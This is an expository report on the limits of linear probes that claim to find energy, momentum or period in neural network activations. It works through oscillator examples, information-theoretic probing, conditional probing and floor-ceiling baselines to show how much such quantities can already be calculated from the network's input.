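# Input-computable baselines for probes that claim to find physical quantities in neural network activations

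## What does it mean to find a physical quantity in a network's activations?

To probe a neural network, a researcher runs it on many inputs, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a small second model, the probe, to predict some property of each input from those numbers. If the predictions are good, the property is in some sense present in the network. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and language models, and now also apply it to physics. For example, they test whether a probe can recover energy, speed or momentum from a network that forecasts a pendulum's motion or generates video of colliding balls.

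Researchers often draw strong conclusions from a probe that fits well. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025), a preprint on language models that continue the trajectories of simulated physical systems, reports internal features that correlate with energy and describes them as capturing "physically meaningful concepts rather than mere numerical patterns". But energy is itself a numerical pattern in the trajectory and can often be calculated from it, so a probe that recovers energy may be recovering a simple statistic of the network's input.

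### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies a vector of numbers by learned weights, usually applies a nonlinear function to the result, and passes the new vector to the next layer. These intermediate vectors are the network's activations. They depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of text, patches of video, time steps of a simulation) and keeps one running vector for each token position. That running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the stream and leave what was there in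 place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write this out, leaving normalisation aside, as

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ. Working backwards through the layers, one finds that the stream at any depth equals the original encoding of the input, h(0), plus everything the layers have added since. This has a consequence for probing that is easy to overlook. Unless some layer has cancelled it, the encoded input is still there as one term of the sum, and a probe on the residual stream of a late layer has access to it along with whatever the network has worked out.

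### Energy, momentum and period

A block of mass m sits on a frictionless table, and a spring of stiffness k connects it to a wall. The block's distance from its resting point is x, and its velocity is v. Somebody pulls the block aside and lets go, and the record of x and v over time is one trajectory.

The energy of the system is E = ½mv² + ½kx², the kinetic energy plus the energy stored in the spring. The momentum is mv, mass times velocity. The period, T = 2π√(m/k), is the time the block takes to go out and back once. It depends on the block and the spring but not on how far the block was initially pulled. A conserved quantity keeps its value along a trajectory. Energy is conserved here because there is no friction, but the block's momentum is not, because the spring exerts a force on it. Total momentum is conserved for balls that collide only with each other. The period is a fixed property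 of the apparatus, but for a probe it behaves much like energy because it has a single value for the whole trajectory.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained small transformers to predict this system's next position and velocity from the previous ones. They generated 5,000 series of 65 time steps, varying the starting position, starting velocity, time step and frequency (equivalently, the period).

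### Fitting a probe

Physics probing mostly uses simulated data, because a simulator provides the true energy or momentum of every trajectory and real footage does not.

1. Simulate many trajectories with different starting conditions and calculate the quantity of interest for each.
2. Feed each trajectory to the trained network with its weights frozen, and record the activation vector h at a chosen layer and position.
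3. Pair each recorded vector with its true value y. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which applies the method to robot controllers, does this for every time step and every layer, so that one can compare layers afterwards.
4. Fit a linear function ŷ = w·h + b on part of the data and score its predictions on the rest.

The usual choice for step 4 is ridge regression. Ordinary least squares picks the weights w and the offset b that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Activation vectors can have thousands of components, however, and an experiment may have only a few hundred trajectories. With more components than examples, least squares can as a rule match the training values exactly even if they are noise. Ridge regression guards against this by charging for large weights. It minimises

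Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

and the researcher sets the penalty λ using the training data alone.

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) give a fairly careful example in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, a preprint on video generators. They rendered 200 simulated videos for each of three scenarios (a rolling object, colliding balls, a projectile), added noise to the encoded videos, and ran each one through a single denoising pass in each of three open video models with 5 to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens that cover the moving object, put every component on a common scale, and fitted ridge probes for speed, direction, momentum, gravity and other quantities.

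The score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions account for. *RAE-NWM* (2026), a preprint on navigation models, gives the two sums used to calculate it, the squared errors of the predictions (SSE) and the squared deviations of the true values from their mean (SST). R² is then 1 − SSE/SST. Suppose three held-out trajectories have energies 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1.1, 2.0 and 2.8. Then SSE = 0.01 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.05, SST = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and R² = 0.975. Predicting the mean of the true values every time would give an R² of 0. R² can be negative on held-out data. Kneifl and colleagues got an average of −0.056 when they shuffled the true values among the videos, about what one would expect when there is nothing for the probe to find. Researchers call a quantity linearly decodable when a linear probe predicts it well on held-out data.

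How test data is held out matters a good deal. Researchers commonly cut a trajectory into overlapping windows, where a window is the stretch of observed data that the network receives at one time. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) explains that windows from one trajectory can share states and transitions, so a random split puts near-copies of the test data into the training set. To avoid this, it assigns whole trajectories to either the training set or the test set, dividing at most one between them. Kneifl and colleagues likewise split by video, in five folds, so that no frame of a test video is used in the fit.

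For energy there is a further reason to do this. All windows from a frictionless trajectory have the same energy label, so a probe that has only learned to tell trajectories apart will score well on the remaining windows of trajectories it was fitted to, even if it has found no relation between activations and energy that holds for new trajectories.

A careless split does not always inflate a probe's score by much. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports probes for a model's running estimate of a hidden process, across 240 pairings of language model and process. The median of the best R² was 0.986 with random splitting, 0.970 when the probe was trained on the first fifth of a stretch of sequence and tested on the rest, and 0.976 on unseen sequences. For one family of processes, though, the stricter splits revealed a steady decline that the random split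 had hidden. These estimates also drift over a sequence, whereas a conserved energy stays constant, so the figures are probably a poor guide to how much leakage could inflate an energy probe's score. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) trained its position probe on 16,000 randomly chosen rows and tested it on 4,000, without regard to which episode they came from. The preprint states that the result does not measure generalisation to new episodes.

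### Recoverable, computed, used

Suppose the split is clean and a probe recovers energy from a forecasting network's activations with R² = 0.99. People draw three different conclusions from this result.

The weakest claim is that the energy is *recoverable*, meaning that some fixed linear function of the activations gives it, to a good approximation, on new trajectories. The score establishes this, at least for trajectories like those in the test. A linear probe can fail even when the network's state determines the energy. *The Objective Decides*, a preprint by Liao and Cao (2026), describes a network that forecasts a wave with a 32-number state. The state determines the energy, but a linear probe reached only R² = 0.13, against 0.99 for a network trained to predict the energy-related quantity itself. A low score also doesn't imply that the network forecasts badly. Kantamneni and colleagues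 point out that a network that has to continue the rule y = wx from one example can compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, or compute x₂/x₁ and multiply by y₁. Both methods give the right answer, but the second never computes w.

A stronger conclusion is that the network *computed* the energy, beyond what its input already shows. The probe's success doesn't establish this for the block on the spring. Suppose the block has a mass of 1 kg and the spring a stiffness of 4 newtons per metre, the same in every trajectory, and the network receives the position, 0.3 m, and the velocity, 0.8 m/s. Then E = ½ × 0.64 + ½ × 4 × 0.09 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50 joules. The energy is input-computable, meaning that it is exactly or nearly a function of the input window. This can also be true when the window contains less information than it does here. An R² of 0.99 is therefore compatible with two explanations.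 The network may have worked out something like the energy while forecasting, or its layers may only carry x and v in various nonlinear and mixed forms, which the regression combines into ½v² + 2x².

The strongest conclusion is that the network *uses* the energy to make its prediction. Kantamneni and colleagues call such a quantity an intermediate, something a transformer uses during its computation that is neither its input nor its output, and they worry that a decodable quantity could instead be a "meaningless byproduct". Liao and Cao tested for use directly in a network that predicts the next state of a pendulum from its full present state. Energy was linearly decodable at R² = 1.00. They replaced the component of the activations along the probe's direction with its value from a different pendulum state and let the network finish its one-step forecast. The forecast did not move in line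 with the substituted energy (the correlation was −0.01). When they attached a new output to the same frozen features and trained it to give the pendulum's turning point, which amounts to its energy, the correlation rose to 0.97. Their explanation is that the full state already determines what happens next, so a network given that state doesn't need the energy to forecast it. The null result is not conclusive, since a network may hold several copies of a quantity and overwriting one leaves the others unchanged. Liao and Cao acknowledge this and treat their positive figures as lower bounds.

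Several papers already warn that a probe can recover a quantity that the network doesn't use. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists this as a main limitation of the method. Barez and colleagues include "claiming causal relevance" among the inappropriate uses of probing, and *RigidBench* (2026) applies the same warning to its own probes of a video model. This report examines the claim that the network computed the quantity, which has had less scrutiny. Kneifl and colleagues make that claim outright. They conclude that physical information is "actively constructed" inside video models and not already present in the input, because their probes score higher on the activations than on the noisy input. In the preprint *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) objects to a similar inference, which compares the activations with the model's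 own output. A probe on the activations may beat a readout of the output only because the information is easier for that probe to extract from the activations, and the output may still contain all of it.

### Where the method came from, and its controls

The name and the standard form of the linear probe go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of an image-recognition network and likened these classifiers to thermometers placed at different points. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. They also saw that probes could test for properties other than object names, and wrote that inserting probes amounts to asking "Is there any information about factor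 ___ present in this part of the model?" In the physics papers, the factor is energy or momentum. Belinkov traces the general idea to work in 2015 by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

Belinkov also asks what a probe's score should be compared with, since a score such as 87.8 can't be judged high or low on its own. Three controls provide comparisons.

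One baseline is to regress the quantity on the input itself, without the network. Kneifl and colleagues do this by averaging the noisy input over the same region as the activations and fitting the same kind of probe to it. Belinkov's review mentions a similar exercise, training a dedicated model to predict the property directly from the input, but treats the result as an upper bound on performance. The same idea can therefore provide either a minimum for the probe to beat or a limit on how well it could do, depending largely on how capable the regression is allowed to be.

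Another baseline is to train the probe on random labels, either by shuffling the true ones or by using the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, to see how much the probe can learn by itself. The last is to probe the same architecture with random weights, because even untrained layers can make a probe more accurate. In 2016, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights in a small network for recognising handwritten digits reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

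## How much of energy, momentum and period can be calculated from the observed window?

Before regressing a quantity on the input, it helps to know what result to expect. For the block on the spring one can work this out on paper. Let the block have a mass of 1 kg, so that its momentum is simply v, and write ω for its angular frequency, 2π divided by the period. The stiffness of the spring is then ω². Without friction, the position follows a cosine,

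x(t) = A cos(ωt + φ)

where A, the amplitude, is the block's greatest distance from its resting point, and φ, the phase, fixes where in its cycle it starts. The velocity is −ωA sin(ωt + φ), and the energy comes to

E = ½v² + ½ω²x² = ½ω²A²

at every moment of the trajectory.

### Windows with positions and velocities

If ω is known and the same in every trajectory, one time step is enough, as in the earlier example of the block at 0.3 m. On clean data, the rest of the window adds no information.

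If the frequency differs between trajectories, a single time step no longer fixes the energy, because a stiffer spring stores more energy at the same displacement. A second time step solves the problem. The energy is the same at both, so ½v₀² + ½ω²x₀² = ½v₁² + ½ω²x₁², and therefore

ω² = (v₁² − v₀²) / (x₀² − x₁²)

This fails only if the two displacements are equal in size, in which case another pair can be used. The formula doesn't include the time between the two readings, so it still works with the varying time steps in Kantamneni and colleagues' data. Two readings from one of their series generally determine the frequency, the period and (at unit mass) the energy.

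### Windows with positions only

Suppose now that the window holds only positions, at intervals of Δt. Write x(t+1) for the reading after x(t). The rule cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b gives

x(t+1) + x(t−1) = 2cos(ωΔt) x(t)

so three consecutive readings determine ωΔt, as long as less than half a period passes between readings. Even spacing is a convenience here. *Retrieving sinusoids from nonuniformly sampled data using recursive formulation* (2016) derives the corresponding relation for three readings at arbitrary known times.

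If ω = 2, Δt = 0.1 and A = 0.5, and the block starts at its turning point, the true energy is ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 joules and the first three positions are 0.5000, 0.4900 and 0.4605.

1. The frequency: (0.5000 + 0.4605) / 0.4900 is 1.960, half of that is 0.980, and the angle with this cosine is 0.2. Dividing by Δt gives ω = 2.
2. The period: 2π/2 = 3.14 seconds.
3. The velocity at the middle reading: (0.4605 − 0.5000) / 0.2 = −0.197.
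4. The energy: ½ × 0.197² + ½ × 4 × 0.4900² = 0.4997.

The shortfall of 0.0003 comes from step 3, since the slope between two points on a curve slightly underestimates the speed halfway between them. Replacing the divisor 2Δt with 2 sin(ωΔt)/ω removes the error. (The example carries all digits through the calculation. Someone who starts from positions rounded to four decimals gets ω = 1.998 and an energy of 0.4988, a first hint of how sensitive three points are.)

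A regression can easily find the relation between three consecutive readings. Alcalde, Widhalm and Yılmaz (2026), in *Time-Delayed Transformers for Data-Driven Modeling of Low-Dimensional Dynamics*, fitted a linear model that predicts each reading of a sine wave from the two before it. Its typical error was 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. A small transformer given the same two readings had an average error of 0.27 over five training runs, on a wave of amplitude 1. Their wave had a single frequency, but where frequency varies, one can fit the relation separately in each window to get that window's ω.

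*A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) uses a damped oscillator as an example. Each displacement is still an exact weighted sum of the previous two, but the weight on the older one is −0.9802 instead of the undamped block's −1. The rate of decay can be calculated from the difference.

A longer window offers a simpler route to the energy. Over whole periods a cosine averages zero and has variance A²/2, so

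E = ω² × (variance of the positions in the window)

In the example this is 4 × 0.125 = 0.5. When all trajectories share one frequency, a probe that recovers energy may therefore have recovered only the spread of the values in the window.

### The form of the regression

A linear regression on the window can explain none of the variance in a quantity that the window fully determines. Suppose ω is the same in all trajectories, the amplitude varies, and every phase is equally likely. Each state (x, v) then has an equally likely counterpart (−x, −v) with the same energy. If a weighted sum w₁x + w₂v raises the prediction for one, it lowers the prediction for the other by the same amount. The best weights are therefore zero, so the regression always predicts the mean energy and R² = 0. Adding more time steps does not help, because reversing the sign of a whole trajectory also leaves its energy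 unchanged.

Adding x² and v² to the inputs lets the regression set their weights to ½ω² and ½, which is the formula for the energy, and R² rises from 0 to 1. Both regressions use the same data. The first R² is an example of a floor, the best R² from a declared set of simple inputs, and the second is an example of a ceiling, the best R² from the full input. A researcher who compared a network's activations only with the regression without the squares could credit the network with an improvement that squaring two numbers would have produced.

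With positions only, the regression needs products of readings at different times. For the undamped block,

x(t)² − x(t−1) x(t+1) = A² sin²(ωΔt)

If the time step is short compared with the period, sin(ωΔt) is close to ωΔt, and dividing by 2Δt² gives approximately ½ω²A², the energy. The three positions above give 0.4934, which is 1.3% too low. Because the calculation doesn't use ω, a regression on products of neighbouring positions can recover energy quite well even when the frequency varies, provided the time step is fixed and short. At ωΔt = 1, or about six readings per period, the result is 29% too low.

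Momentum is easier to calculate than energy. For two balls whose masses m₁ and m₂ are the same in all trajectories, total momentum is m₁v₁ + m₂v₂, so a linear regression on the velocities recovers it with R² = 1. Between collisions the balls move at constant velocity, so differences of positions give the velocities exactly, and a linear regression on two successive positions of each ball works just as well. A linear baseline is therefore a serious test of a claim about momentum, but it doesn't test a claim about energy.

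If amplitudes vary, a regression on linear or squared terms cannot give the period exactly, because doubling every position in a window doubles the linear terms and quadruples the squared ones but leaves the period unchanged. Calculating the period requires a ratio, as in the formulas for ω above, or a regression flexible enough to approximate one.

When the frequency varies, how well energy can be predicted from a single time step depends on the range of frequencies. Kantamneni and colleagues drew starting positions and velocities uniformly between −1 and 1, and ω uniformly between π/4 and 5π/4. At unit mass, the best possible prediction of energy from the first state alone is ½v² plus ½x² times the average of ω², with an R² of about 0.50. This figure is calculated from their sampling ranges and is not one of their results, as they probed for other quantities. A second time step raises R²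 to 1, but only for a regression that can form the ratio that gives ω².

### Where the calculation breaks down

If the masses are hidden, the block's energy and momentum cannot be calculated from a window of positions and velocities. The block's frequency depends on the ratio of stiffness to mass, so doubling both leaves its motion unchanged but doubles its energy and momentum. A collision between two balls gives only the ratio of their masses, because their velocity changes are inversely proportional to their masses.

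In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues met this limit with real data. They trained a network on 30 years of motion of 31 solar system bodies and inferred the force law and the bodies' masses. They could infer only relative masses and had to fix the Sun's at 1, because nothing in their method could set the overall scale. Sometimes even the ratio of two masses can't be determined from the motion. *Trajectory Synthesis for Fisher Information Maximization* (2017) describes a cart carrying a two-link pendulum with frictionless joints, for which no trajectory allows both link masses to be estimated independently.

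The baseline can still predict energy well when the mass is hidden. Suppose masses vary uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5 kg, independently of the motion, and the energy per kilogram has a standard deviation equal to its mean. Predicting each energy as if the mass were 1 kg then gives an R² of 0.86. A probe could therefore score 0.85 for energy in such an experiment even if the activations contained no information about the masses.

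An unobserved position is often less of an obstacle than an unknown mass, because earlier readings can substitute for it. Duthé and colleagues simulated two masses coupled by springs and gave a one-layer transformer the displacement of only one of them. The transformer failed to reproduce the motion from three successive readings, but with four it recovered both of the system's natural frequencies. The full state also has four unknowns, two positions and two velocities. If the masses and springs are the same in every trajectory, four readings of one mass's displacement generally determine the other's motion, and therefore the total energy. The same count gives six readings for three masses moving along a line, a system like one that researchers have given to a language model. For nonlinear systems, the general result is Takens' embedding theorem. As Duthé and colleagues state it, 2d + 1 delayed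 readings of a typical measurement are enough to reconstruct motion on a d-dimensional set of states.

The three-point calculation is exact on clean data but very sensitive to noise. If each position in the example has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, or 1% of the amplitude, the velocity from step 3 has a typical error of 0.035, which is tolerable against a top speed of 1. But the frequency from step 1 has a typical error of about 0.6 on a true value of 2, and about one time in twenty the ratio exceeds 2, so no frequency satisfies the equation. Repeated differencing makes these errors worse. *USF Spectral Estimation* (2025) avoids it because it amplifies the noise in the samples and spoils the frequency estimate.

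A longer window allows a much more precise estimate of frequency. The Cramér-Rao bound is the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate can have, given the noise. *Rapid parameter determination of discrete damped sinusoidal oscillations* (2020) shows that the bound for an oscillation's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio and the cube of the window's duration, as long as the window contains enough oscillations. Sampling faster within the same window helps much less, because the variance is then inversely proportional only to the number of readings, according to a supplement to *Reshaped Three-Body Interactions and the Observation of an Efimov State* (2023). In the example, 63 readings at the original spacing cover two periods, and the bound allows a typical error in ω of about 0.001. *Cramer-Rao bound analog of Bayes rule* (2015) shows that in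 long records the error bound for a sine wave's amplitude is the same whether or not one knows its frequency.

Calculating energy from the variance can also fail when the window is shorter than a period, even without noise. Half a period that begins at a turning point has the full variance of A²/2 and gives the right energy, 0.5. Half a period that begins as the block passes its resting point covers only one side of the motion, and the same formula gives 0.095. A baseline built from simple summary statistics can thus score poorly on short windows because of the choice of statistics, even when those windows determine the energy.

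Forecasting models often rescale their input. *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) distinguishes between using one scale for the whole dataset and using a separate scale for each window. One scale for the dataset is harmless because the regression can absorb it into its weights, but a separate scale for each window removes the amplitude.

*FreDN* (2025) describes reversible instance normalisation, a common form of normalisation. It subtracts the window's mean and divides by the window's standard deviation before passing the result to the model, then reverses both steps on the model's output. If the window covers a whole number of periods, all oscillations with the same frequency and phase enter the model as the same curve, √2 cos(ωt + φ), whatever their amplitude. Normalisation preserves the period and any rate of decay. *Transformer-guided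 Variable Projection for Phasor and Fault-Time Estimation Under DDC Offset* (2026) presents a method for analysing electrical faults that divides each window by its peak value, because the decay rate it needs does not depend on scale.

If all trajectories share one frequency and the measurements are noise-free, the rescaled window contains no information about energy, and a probe that found energy in the layers that process this window would point to a fault in the experiment. If the frequency varies, part of the energy can be calculated from ω² alone. If the measurements contain noise of a fixed size, the noise is larger in the rescaled window of a small oscillation, so the window retains some information about the amplitude.

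### Learning energy from states

Several methods search for conserved quantities in trajectory data without probing a forecasting network. *AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2020) treats the equations of motion as unknown and uses only the observed trajectories. *Data-Driven Discovery of Conservation Laws from Trajectories via Neural Deflation* (Chen, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2024) does something similar with discrete snapshots of harmonic oscillators and more complicated systems. The success of these methods confirms that the conserved quantities are functions of the data.

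In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, a preprint from a university course project, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) measured how well networks can learn energy from complete states. They simulated projectiles, pendulums and a mass on a spring, and trained networks to turn each state into a single number. The main term in the training loss penalised changes in that number between successive time steps, and a second term kept the network from giving every trajectory the same number. They compared a black-box network, which could combine position and velocity in any way, with a structured one that had to add a function of velocity to a function of position. The true energy of all three systems is a sum of this kind.

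Some of the networks also had an alignment term, which compared their output for the first state of each trajectory with the true energy, up to scale and offset. The preprint's abstract mentions this term only for the black-box network, but according to the methods section, the structured network had it too. The figures below are squared correlations with the true energy, which are more lenient than the R² defined earlier because they ignore errors of scale and offset.

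| Network | True energies used in training | Projectile | Pendulum | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | first state of each trajectory | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Black box with alignment | first state of each trajectory | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Black box without alignment | none | 0.711 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

So neither of the successful networks learned energy from motion alone. Bukowski and colleagues attribute the collapse in the last row to the many conserved quantities a network could learn, of which energy is only one. A projectile's horizontal velocity, for example, is also conserved. For the spring there may be a simpler explanation, which they do not test. Their time steps are 0.005 seconds apart and the spring's period is about 2 seconds, so the position barely changes from one step to the next. A network that returned the position would therefore incur a very small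 penalty, and its output would have zero correlation with energy by the sign-reversal argument.

Bukowski and colleagues also ran what amounts to an input baseline. With the stiffness fixed at 10, a sparse regression of the true energy on simple functions of the spring's state returned the exact formula, 5.00x² + 0.50v². It also returned the exact formula for the pendulum, with a cosine of the angle in place of x². They rightly present this only as a check that their list of functions contained the answer. The result is more useful for judging a probe, because it means that energy in these datasets can be calculated from a single time step and that a regression easily finds the formula.

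A regression that finds only part of the formula can still score well. After a short training schedule on the pendulum, a weighted sum of such functions depended mostly on the squared velocity and very little on the angle, but it scored 0.78. More data and longer training raised the score to 0.9998.

Noise had much less effect here than in the three-point calculation because the states include velocities. With 1% noise, the structured network's figures fell to between 0.986 and 0.987, and the aligned black box's to between 0.978 and 0.993. Each figure comes from one training run, so the differences between the two networks may not mean much.

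The preprint's title refers to another experiment, in which a generative model predicted each next state from the present one. Its pendulum trajectories were close to the true ones, with a mean squared error of 0.00034, but their energy varied, with a standard deviation of 0.023 within a trajectory. That is 36,000 times the standard deviation for the true trajectories, in large part because the true value is close to zero. The model's input at each step was a full state, from which the regression's formula gives the energy exactly. A probe could therefore recover energy almost perfectly from such a model, even though the model does not conserve it.

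## If activations are computed from the input, what can a probe add?

One objection applies to every kind of input baseline. A network's activations are a function of its input, and a probe's prediction is a function of the activations, so the network and the probe together amount to a regression on the input. If the baseline can be any function of the input, it can copy the network and the probe and get the same R². No network could then pass a test for representing energy that required its probe to beat the baseline, even if the network did represent energy.

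Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument about language models. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much one's uncertainty about one thing (a word's part of speech, say) falls when one learns another (the activations). The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that processing a variable cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. For a window W, activations h computed from W, and a quantity Y, it reads

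I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; W)

Activations often contain as much information about a property as the input does. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT, a widely used language model, never produces the same vector for two different words in context. One could then in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The assumption is mild, because two long vectors of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly, and it is equally plausible for a network with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representations. By the same reasoning, we would learn from a perfect probe for energy that energy is a function of the observed motion, which we can already work out on paper.

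The inequality holds only if W includes everything the network receives. A baseline given less information than the network can perform worse than the probe for that reason alone, for instance when the researcher has first averaged the video over a region.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. They assume that BERT's vectors identify the word, so those vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's. But BERT's estimated information about parts of speech was lower than fastText's in six of eleven languages, in Turkish by about 4% of the total uncertainty. They attribute this to finite training data. The theorem concerns probes that can find any function, but real probes have to learn from a limited number of examples. They therefore recommend that future work define "ease of extraction" more rigorously,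 but do not attempt this themselves.

### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) offer such a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their motivating example is an intercepted, encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else, the message is useless until someone decrypts it.

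They therefore measure information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. Each predictor f takes an input X and returns a probability distribution for Y. The remaining uncertainty is what the best member of the family leaves:

Hᵥ(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log f(Y | X) over all f in V

The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty that X brings about,

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

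where Hᵥ(Y) is the uncertainty when the predictor does not receive X. If V contains all functions, this is ordinary mutual information. Suppose instead that V contains only linear regressions whose output is a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½. Then −log f is the squared error plus a constant, and the definition reduces to

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Var(Y) − smallest mean squared error = R² × Var(Y)

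So the R² of a linear probe, given enough data, already measures usable information as a share of the variance.

Suppose the block on the spring has the same frequency in every trajectory, and its energies are spread evenly between 0 and 1 joule, with a variance of 0.083. By the sign-reversal argument, x and v contain no linearly usable information about the energy. A single layer that outputs x² and v² raises that information from 0 to 0.083, the maximum possible, without changing the mutual information with the energy.

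Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, says there is no violation, because features create no new information and only make existing information more usable. The two papers differ only in wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and V-information is a different quantity that need not obey it.

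Layers can also make a quantity harder to extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a preprint, points out that a highly nonlinear encoding may contain much information about a quantity in total, but little that is usable. Liao and Cao's wave forecaster seems to be an example, since its state determined the energy but a linear probe reached only 0.13.

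A network cannot add information about energy to its window, but it can make the energy accessible to a probe that could not have extracted it from the window. Whether it does so depends on V, the family of functions the probe may use. The claim that energy is linearly decodable from the activations but not from the window is testable, but a network that squares two numbers satisfies it. Once V includes quadratic functions, the same network adds nothing that the probe could not compute from the window. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about the form in which the network encodes the quantity, and advise choosing it for reasons outside the theory.

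A small V also makes estimation easier. Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with many components, but Xu and colleagues prove that when V contains only linear predictors with bounded weights, the error in estimating V-information shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

### Adding the activations to the baseline

Researchers commonly probe the baseline and the activations separately and subtract one score from the other. Hewitt and colleagues object that this penalises activations for lacking what the baseline already supplies. Suppose that the block's position and velocity are independent and normally distributed, and that its kinetic and potential energy have equal variance. A baseline regression on x² alone explains half the variance of the total energy, and so does a probe on activations that carry only v². Subtracting the scores gives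 0, even though adding the activations to the baseline regression raises its R² from 0.5 to 1.

Their remedy, conditional probing, trains one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B and the activations joined into one long vector. For a continuous quantity and linear probes, the result is a difference in R²:

gain = R²(B and h) − R²(B)

In the example the gain is 0.5.

Hewitt and colleagues compared subtraction with conditional probing on ELMo, a language model with a layer of fixed word vectors followed by two layers that take account of context. With the fixed vectors as the baseline, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the second layer's apparent deficit relative to the first therefore came from losing information about the word itself,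 which the baseline still had. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve contextual layers, part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors also persisted into deeper layers than subtraction suggested. The two methods agreed for sentiment and for names of people and places.

Conditional probing does not answer the objection by itself. When B is the whole window, the gain is zero for every network if V contains all functions, but the gain for energy can be as high as 1 if V is linear.

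### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.3 is small if the window would have allowed 1 and large if it would have allowed only 0.35. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a single-author preprint, therefore adds an upper reference point. One declares some restricted information O, which is part of the full input W or a summary of it, and calculates

floor = 1 − mean[Var(Y | O)] / Var(Y)

ceiling = 1 − mean[Var(Y | W)] / Var(Y)

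Var(Y | O) is the variance that Y still has once O is known, and the mean is taken over all values of O. The floor is thus the highest R² that any function of O can reach, and the ceiling is the highest that any function of the full input can reach. By the data-processing inequality no probe on the activations can exceed the ceiling, apart from sampling error. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

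U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For energy in Kantamneni and colleagues' data, with the first state as O, the floor is the 0.50 calculated earlier and the ceiling is 1. A probe that scores 0.80 has therefore recovered 60% of the headroom.

These definitions allow any function of O. The linear regression on x and v explained none of the variance in energy, but this gives a floor of 0 only if the claim is also limited to linear predictors. Otherwise, the floor for x and v at a fixed frequency is 1.

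Headroom can vanish in two ways. Garg describes them for a case where Y depends on O and a hidden variable Z, and the rest of the input provides evidence about Z. In the example, Z is the squared frequency ω².

One possibility is that Y hardly depends on Z, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity. The floor then rises towards the ceiling. Garg proves an upper bound on the headroom in terms of how steeply Y changes with Z. For the spring the bound is exact, because energy is linear in ω² and clean later readings reveal ω²:

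headroom = mean[x⁴/4] × Var(ω²) / Var(energy)

With Kantamneni and colleagues' ranges, this is 0.05 × 18.8 / 1.87 = 0.50. If the frequencies varied by only 5% on either side of the middle of the range, it would be 0.05 × 0.103 / 0.713 = 0.007. A probe could then score 0.99 on activations that contained no information about the frequency.

The other possibility, weak identification, is that Y depends on Z but the input contains little information about Z. The ceiling then falls towards the floor. Garg's bound for this case is proportional to the mutual information between Z and the evidence, given O. This happens with the spring when the window is short and noisy, because the later readings barely constrain the frequency. The extreme case is a hidden mass that varies independently of the motion. In the earlier example, energy per kilogram predicted energy with an R² of 0.86 and nothing else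 in the window could improve on this, so the floor and ceiling are both 0.86.

### What a claim about physics has to specify

If O is the whole window and energy is a function of it, the floor and ceiling are both 1, so the headroom is zero and U is undefined. No probe score can then show that the network added anything. Someone who claims that a network computes energy must therefore name a restricted O or a restricted class of predictors.

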